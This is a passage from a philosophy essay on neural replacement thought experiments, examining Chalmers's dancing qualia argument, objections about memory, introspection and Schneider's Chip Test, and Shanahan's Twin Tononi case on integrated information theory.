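In all the clear cases, we can detect the error from something other than the mistaken report. The woman with Anton syndrome walks into objects. The experimenter knows which photograph the participant chose, and a pedestrian can learn that she has been talking to two different men. In Schwitzgebel's example, people's descriptions of ordinary experience conflict, so we can tell that somebody is wrong even if we don't know who.

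The headset study left traces in the scene itself, and removing colour from peripheral vision can also affect behaviour. *Color needs luminance for visual selection during scene search* cites experiments in which people looked for objects in scenes that had no colour away from the point of gaze. The missing colour changed their search times and eye movements. Similarly, users of real implants get different signals from their devices and report the difference.

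The patient with perfect chips would leave no such trace, and the explanations of the real errors would not apply to her. The chips would monitor her vision exactly as her neurons would have, and she would attend and remember as well as before. If she were wrong about her experience, it would be because experience depends on something the chips lack, and none of these cases is evidence that it does.

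The fact that every known error leaves a trace does not support Chalmers, because researchers could not have identified an error that left none. The real cases show that people can sincerely misdescribe what they see and why they act. People with Anton syndrome probably also misdescribe what they are experiencing at that moment. These cases make Joe's mistake somewhat more plausible, but they do not show that replacing neurons with chips would cause it.

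## Whether the subject could detect a change

If the chips work perfectly, an observer could not detect a change. The patient seems better placed, because any experience she has is her own, and she would surely notice if the apple in front of her turned from red to blue. Chalmers's dancing qualia argument, his separate argument that the colour stays the same, relies on this thought.

### The experiment with a switch

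Suppose, for the sake of a reductio, that a person looking at an apple experiences red, while her silicon isomorph looking at the same apple experiences blue. Chalmers then argues as follows:

1. Between the two we can place nine other isomorphs, with 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the brain replaced. Ten steps therefore lead from red to blue.
2. Red and blue are so different that ten unnoticeable steps could not connect them. At least two neighbours must have experiences that one person could tell apart.
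3. The only physical difference between these neighbours is a circuit, at most a tenth of the brain, that consists of neurons in one and chips in the other.
4. Surgeons give the neighbour with the neural circuit a copy of the silicon one as a backup. A switch determines which of the two affects the rest of her brain.
5. Until they flip the switch, the backup does nothing, so she still sees red. Afterwards she is physically just like her neighbour except for an idle circuit, so she has her neighbour's experience, say blue.
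6. Her functional organization is the same as if nobody had flipped the switch. She therefore reports a constant red and shows no surprise, even if the surgeons flip it repeatedly and the colours "dance" before her eyes.
7. A rational person who is paying attention would notice such a large change. So her experience does not change, and the supposition is false.

A made-up example shows why step 2 works. Suppose the smallest colour difference people can notice is one unit, and red and blue are 50 units apart. Ten steps from red to blue must then average at least 5 units, so at least one step must be 5 units or more, which is easy to notice.

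Both circuits receive input all the time, so the idle one is always in the right state to take over, but only one sends signals to the rest of the brain. Schwitzgebel raises what he calls a quibble in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*. A brain with a switch and two parallel circuits is not organized quite like a brain without them, and this could matter if experience depends on the whole system. Chalmers thinks the idle circuit is irrelevant while it has no effect on anything else. The surgeons could also destroy the old circuit as they flip the switch.

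### Why Chalmers finds the result incredible

Joe, the half-replaced subject, is out of touch with his experience, but it doesn't have to change suddenly while he watches. In the switch case, the change is immediate and happens to something the subject is looking straight at. Chalmers concludes that if she could miss it, only "the most slender of threads" would connect consciousness and cognition. Mogensen points out that this second subject is conscious throughout, unlike someone whose experience has gaps.

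The argument also applies to a subject who would lose her experience instead of seeing blue. Two neighbouring stages of the replacement would differ noticeably in how vivid her experience was, and switching back and forth between their circuits would make it go from vivid to tepid and back.

Chalmers also argues that if experience depended on low-level molecular properties of the brain, everyone's experience of colour might be constantly changing. These properties change from moment to moment while the brain's functions stay the same. Natural selection would keep the functions stable, because they affect survival, but not properties that make no difference to them. We dismiss the possibility of constant change because we assume that we would notice it, and anyone who accepts dancing qualia in the surgical case has given up that assumption.

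This is a serious problem for someone who thinks any physical detail might affect experience, but less so for someone who holds a biological view and specifies which property matters. If experience depends on a chemical process that all healthy neurons share, exchanging one sodium ion for another will not affect it, but replacing the neuron with silicon may. Chalmers says that only the functional level provides a principled way to decide which physical changes could affect experience. A defender of the biological view would reply that a well-supported theory of the chemistry would provide another, though nobody has such a theory yet.

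In 1995, Chalmers thought opponents would find dancing qualia an order of magnitude harder to accept than fading qualia, but by 2010 he had changed his mind about which argument was stronger.

### What the switch cannot test

Chalmers acknowledges several loopholes, one of which concerns slight differences. If the isomorph sees a red only 8 units darker than the original, ten steps of 0.8 units can connect them, and nobody would expect the subject to notice any of those steps. Larger steps would narrow this loophole without closing it. With a quarter of the brain replaced at each step, only four steps are needed, but a difference of 3 units could still go unnoticed.

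The steps also can't be too large. If the switch replaced half the brain, flipping it might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one. Chalmers thinks a fifth or a quarter may be small enough. He adds that colour experience probably depends mainly on a small area of the visual cortex. If so, one switch could produce the whole difference in colour experience while replacing little of the brain, and the argument would rule out even the smallest noticeable difference.

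A subject might also miss a change at the edge of vision if they weren't attending to it. An opponent who relies on this would have to hold that the brain's material affects the experienced colour of unattended things but not of things the subject looks at. Chalmers finds this view theoretically very unattractive.

The remaining loopholes concern speed and history. A circuit that runs much faster than the brain can't take over from a neural one unless the surgeons first slow it down, and the experiment would then not test whether speed affects colour experience. A switch also can't change the subject's past, so it wouldn't reveal a difference if people born in the Southern Hemisphere saw green where their physical duplicates born in the Northern Hemisphere saw red. Chalmers considers both hypotheses coherent but arbitrary. The one about history would require the distant past to affect present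 experience without leaving any physical trace in the brain.

### What noticing a change requires

To notice that a colour has changed, a person needs some record of the earlier colour, a comparison between it and the present one, and a judgment that they differ. Suppose the colour area of the subject's brain sends a signal of 7.5 for a red apple and 2 for a blue one. Another part stores each signal for one step and compares it with the next. If they differ by more than 1, she judges that the colour has changed. She has already been looking at a red apple when the following sequence begins:

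| Step | Apple | Circuit in use | Experience | Signal | Stored signal | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Neurons | Red | 7.5 | 7.5 | No change |
| 2 | Red | Chips | Blue | 7.5 | 7.5 | No change |
| 3 | Red | Neurons | Red | 7.5 | 7.5 | No change |
| 4 | Blue | Neurons | Blue | 2 | 7.5 | Change |

If the view Chalmers wants to refute is true, the subject's experience turns from red to blue at both step 2 and step 4. She notices the change only at step 4, because that is the only step at which the comparison receives two different signals.

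But the stored signal is not an experience, so the table doesn't show what remembering the apple after the switch would be like for her. van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, argue that she would remember it as blue. They think people remember what they have seen by reactivating some of the mechanisms they saw it with, including the visual cortex. They call their subject CarboBob when his neural visual cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon one is. When SiliBob recalls the apple from a moment ago, his silicon cortex produces the memory, so he remembers a blue apple. He also sees a blue apple, so he notices no change.

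According to van Heuveln and colleagues, Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. If an experience of red gives way to an experience of blue, it doesn't follow that anyone experiences the transition. They suggest we could even describe the switch as alternating between two individuals, each with unchanging colour experiences. They don't rely on this description, since people disagree about what makes someone the same individual.

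Chalmers's limit on the size of the circuit partly answers the idea that there are two individuals. Few people would say that a patient becomes someone else when surgeons replace a small part of her visual cortex. Van Heuveln and colleagues try to avoid this intuition by imagining a switch that instantly replaces Bob's whole brain with a copy in the other material and destroys the old one. The new brain would be the same even if the old one had never existed, so its owner could hardly notice a difference between them. They claim that the original case is similar in every way that matters, but Chalmers could deny this, since he excludes large replacements because they might create a new person.

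Their best argument, which doesn't depend on counting people, starts from the premise that experience depends on a person's present physical state. If so, SiliBob's experience just after the switch is the same as it would have been if the silicon cortex had been connected all along. With the cortex always connected, he would have had no change to experience, so he doesn't experience one after the switch. Chalmers can't easily object, because he thinks it implausible that the past affects experience except through present physical structure.

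Chalmers accepts that the subject wouldn't notice the change, and he treats this result as absurd. Van Heuveln and colleagues explain why it might not be. At each moment, the subject's memory agrees with what she sees, and her mistake is about an experience she no longer has. This is more like change blindness than like Joe's mistake about the uniform in front of him.

They reject the alternative that the brain keeps past experiences in a kind of databank, arguing that a physical store can't contain an experience as such. But they also say that Bob would notice the change if he had such a databank, which seems to concede too much. Even if remembering the apple still felt red after the switch, his brain would receive the same signals when it compared the memory with the apple, so Bob would say that nothing had changed. He would then have a red memory and a blue apple in mind together and judge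 them to be alike, which is much harder to accept.

### Two colours at once

We can remove memory from the experiment. Each side of the brain processes the opposite half of the visual field, so surgeons could install the switch on one side only and show the patient a red wall. If the silicon circuit produced blue, half the wall would look red to her and half would look blue at the same time, but she would say that the whole wall was red.

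Hawthorne's *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* describes a similar case, except that the subjects are physical duplicates and nobody has had surgery. Someone tells Fred and Twin Fred that, during the next five minutes, the right half of what they experience will suddenly change colour three or four times without their knowing when. Fred's informant is lying, and Fred sees continuous red, but the right half of Twin Fred's experience really does switch between red and blue. After three minutes, both men compare the colours on the left and right and hesitantly judge, correctly, that they are the same. After four minutes they make the same judgment, but Twin Fred is wrong because the right half of his experience is now blue.

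Hawthorne doesn't find it obvious that such a case is possible. He uses it against philosophers who hold that experience could vary independently of everything physical, and who also think that the meaning of a concept like Chalmers's "this quality" is the quality it picks out. On their theory, Twin Fred's judgment about left and right after three minutes has the same content as the trivial claim that a colour is the same as itself, yet he is right to hesitate over it.

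The half-red wall is the hardest version of the neural replacement case to accept. The patient looks at two very different colours side by side and can't tell that they differ, and a theory of memory doesn't help explain this. Someone who accepts Mogensen's neural holism can avoid this problem, because that view implies that the surgeons couldn't change half of her visual experience by replacing the neurons that encode it. Anyone who thinks that local circuits produce local experiences has to explain how her judgment could be so wrong.

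### The introspection module

Schwitzgebel's toy model of introspection offers an explanation of why the patient would not detect the change. In the model, an introspection module sends the colour area a query about whether an experience of red is occurring, and the response determines the judgement. If surgeons replace the colour area with chips that produce no experience of red but respond exactly as the neurons would have, the module still receives a "yes" and the patient judges that she is experiencing red. If they replace only one side of the colour area, the module receives the same "yes" from both sides, and she judges that the whole wall looks red to her.

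Schwitzgebel compares this to looking at a green tree 50 feet away in good light. Someone replaces it with a red tree and installs a device that turns its red light into green light. A person with excellent eyesight will still call the tree green, unsurprisingly, because her eyes receive the same light as before. Introspection could likewise be reliable in ordinary life and fail when surgeons change the experience but preserve every signal from it.

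In the model, the experience and the judgment happen in different places, and some people will reject it for that reason. Schwitzgebel therefore considers a version in which the module's own state determines the experience, so if the module represents red, the person necessarily experiences red. Replacing the colour area then makes no difference to her as long as the module receives the same signals. To produce dancing qualia, the surgeons have to install a backup for the module itself. This silicon backup represents the colour in the same functional way and has the same effects on the rest of the brain, but by supposition it produces a different experience.

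In this version, Schwitzgebel suggests that the subject has no concept or memory suited to tracking the difference, not that the module receives a misleading signal from elsewhere. If most people saw a particular maroon, blinked, and then saw a slightly different one, they would miss the change because their concepts and memories of colour are too coarse. He admits that red and green are much further apart than two maroons. The patient also has good concepts of red and green, which she uses every day. But she applies them through the functional state she is in, and both modules put her in the state that leads to "red".

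In a real brain, introspection may involve many areas that affect one another, and Schwitzgebel thinks Chalmers has to show that no combination of the two explanations would cover it. This seems reasonable, because in the experiment as Chalmers himself describes it, every part of the brain outside the replaced circuit receives the usual signals, however introspection works.

Aides points out that if the brain is partly random, the neural circuit and its backup could drift into different states even with the same input. He imagines running a partly random program twice to make two slightly different videos. Each looks normal, but a third video made by alternating their frames may flicker. Switching between the circuits might similarly produce a pattern that neither would produce alone, and the subject might notice it.

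If the neural and silicon circuits drift apart, the subject might notice a flicker when the surgeons switch between them. That could defeat Chalmers's claim that she would notice nothing, but it wouldn't show whether silicon changes experience, because two circuits made of ordinary neurons could drift apart and produce the same flicker. The surgeons could test for this by copying the active circuit's state into the idle one just before each switch. If the flicker then stopped, the mismatch between signals must have caused it, not the material alone.

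### The chip test

Susan Schneider's Chip Test, which replaces parts of the subject's brain with a new material piece by piece, depends on the subject's ability to notice a loss. If the subject reports that her vision has gone blank or that she no longer feels pain, the material has failed. If she reports that everything is as vivid as before, the material seems to have passed.

Udell and Schwitzgebel objected in 2021 that the chips would produce the favourable report whether or not they supported experience. Suppose chips replace a brain region that normally hosts the feeling of thirst. The introspection module queries the region and receives the usual signal, so the subject concludes, after careful attention, that she feels just as thirsty as before. The manufacturer need not have designed the chips to deceive anyone, because chips that copy neurons' inputs and outputs will also copy the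 signals those neurons send to introspection. The objection is related to Schwitzgebel's question of whom the sceptic should trust.

If the subject says that her thirst has disappeared, the chip must have sent different signals from the neurons it replaced. Her thirst may have gone because of that change in function, as a voice sounds different through a cochlear implant, and a better chip of the same material might restore it. The test could therefore protect patients from badly made chips, but it can't isolate the effect of the material, because the report changes only when the function does.

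Making the trial temporary doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the subject uses the chips for an hour, switches back to her neurons, and tries to remember the hour. If the surgeons have updated her neurons to include everything the chips learned, she will remember a vivid hour. If they haven't, she will remember nothing of it. Either way, her memory will be the same whether or not she experienced anything while using the chips.

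### Evidence that only the subject has

Perhaps, as Vacchablogga allows, the patient's experience during the operation is evidence for her alone. Hawthorne considers a view of this kind, taken from Chalmers, that a person's evidence consists of the facts about her experience. On this view, Fred and Twin Fred have very different evidence after four minutes, because Fred has red on both sides and Twin Fred has red on the left and blue on the right. Twin Fred would be wildly irrational to judge that the sides match, since he would be ignoring overwhelming evidence that they don't. Hawthorne finds this implausible. He thinks evidence consists of what a person knows, or is in a position to know, about her experience, and Twin Fred is not in a position to know that his right half is blue.

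If Hawthorne is right, the patient has no private evidence of a change. On the view he rejects, she has some but can't use it, because her judgments, decisions and words all follow the functional organization that the surgeons have preserved. If she resolves before the operation to squeeze the doctor's hand as soon as the apple looks different, she won't squeeze it even if the apple comes to look blue to her. A diary wouldn't help, because she would write the same entries whether or not her experience had changed. Direct phenomenal beliefs, in Chalmers's sense, wouldn't help either, since she could have a true one about each colour and still judge the colours to be the same. If van Heuveln and colleagues are right about memory, she couldn't keep the evidence even for a moment, since the circuit in use at the time would supply her memory of any earlier colour.

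Warning the patient about the switch would give her a reason to be less confident, whatever her experience was like. Hawthorne suggests that ordinary people may know that two parts of their visual field look alike, but that Fred doesn't, because he has been given a reason to worry. A patient who knows that her circuits may change how colours look to her is in the same position, and looking harder at the apple will not restore her confidence.

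### A theorist who learns that his brain is digital

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, imagines that the patient is an opponent of functionalism, Giulio Tononi, whose integrated information theory (IIT) implies that a conventional computer simulating a brain would have almost no consciousness. Without Tononi's knowledge, tiny robots take over the connections of his neurons one at a time and pass the signals to an external computer, which computes what each neuron would have done. Shanahan moves the processing to a computer because chips wired together like neurons might preserve the feedback loops that IIT requires. When all the neurons are inactive, the result is Twin Tononi, who behaves exactly like the original and continues to defend IIT.

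Someone then shows Twin Tononi a scan that reveals how his brain works. Shanahan thinks Twin Tononi has three options. He can refuse to believe the scan, accept that he isn't conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Refusing to believe good evidence would reflect badly on him. He is unlikely to deny his own consciousness, because Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch call it the one fact they are absolutely certain of. So Twin Tononi will probably change his mind about functionalism, and the original Tononi will have to say that Twin Tononi is wrong about being conscious.

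Given this story, Tononi needs to explain how he knows he isn't the twin. But Twin Tononi's change of mind is not evidence that he is conscious, because he would change it whether or not he was. Suppose someone shows the original Tononi, who has had no surgery, a convincing forgery of the same scan. He would reason the same way and abandon the same theory. According to IIT, he would be wrong only about having a digital brain, while his twin would be wrong only about being conscious. Neither could discover his mistake by introspection.

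Shanahan also imagines torturing Twin Tononi, who screams and begs for mercy but, according to IIT, feels nothing. The experimenters then reactivate the original neurons, after adjusting them to include what the simulation learned, and Tononi remembers terrible pain. He could consistently say that the memory is false, and complain only that having it is horrible. So the experimenters offer him $10,000 to go through the procedure again, and promise to erase the memory before they switch him back. Shanahan argues that this would be easy money if Tononi believed his theory, but doubts that even the most committed supporter of IIT would accept.

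He is probably right about what people would do, but they could refuse without secretly believing in functionalism. A person who was 99% sure he would feel nothing might still refuse. If he would pay more than a million dollars to avoid torture, avoiding a 1% risk of it is worth more than $10,000 to him. His refusal would show he wasn't certain of IIT, and very few people are that certain of any theory of consciousness.

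Shanahan also questions how anyone could know they were conscious if IIT were true. He argues that Tononi's high level of integrated information, Φ, plays no part in causing Tononi to say that he is conscious, so Tononi has no better grounds for saying it than his twin. This may go too far, because the feedback loops that make Φ high are also among the causes of what Tononi says, even though nobody's brain calculates its own Φ before they speak. His twin's words have different causes, much as the same message can come from fluid in one computer and from a voltage in another.

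Shanahan describes a system that could detect the change. It calculates Φ for any system whose structure it examines, including itself. When it is made of neurons, it finds that its own Φ is high and announces that it is conscious. If it is then rebuilt as a digital simulation, it repeats the calculation, finds a low value and announces that it is not conscious. A patient with this ability would know that surgeons had replaced her neurons by inspecting her hardware, as the doctor can. To conclude that her experience had gone, she would already need good reason to believe IIT.
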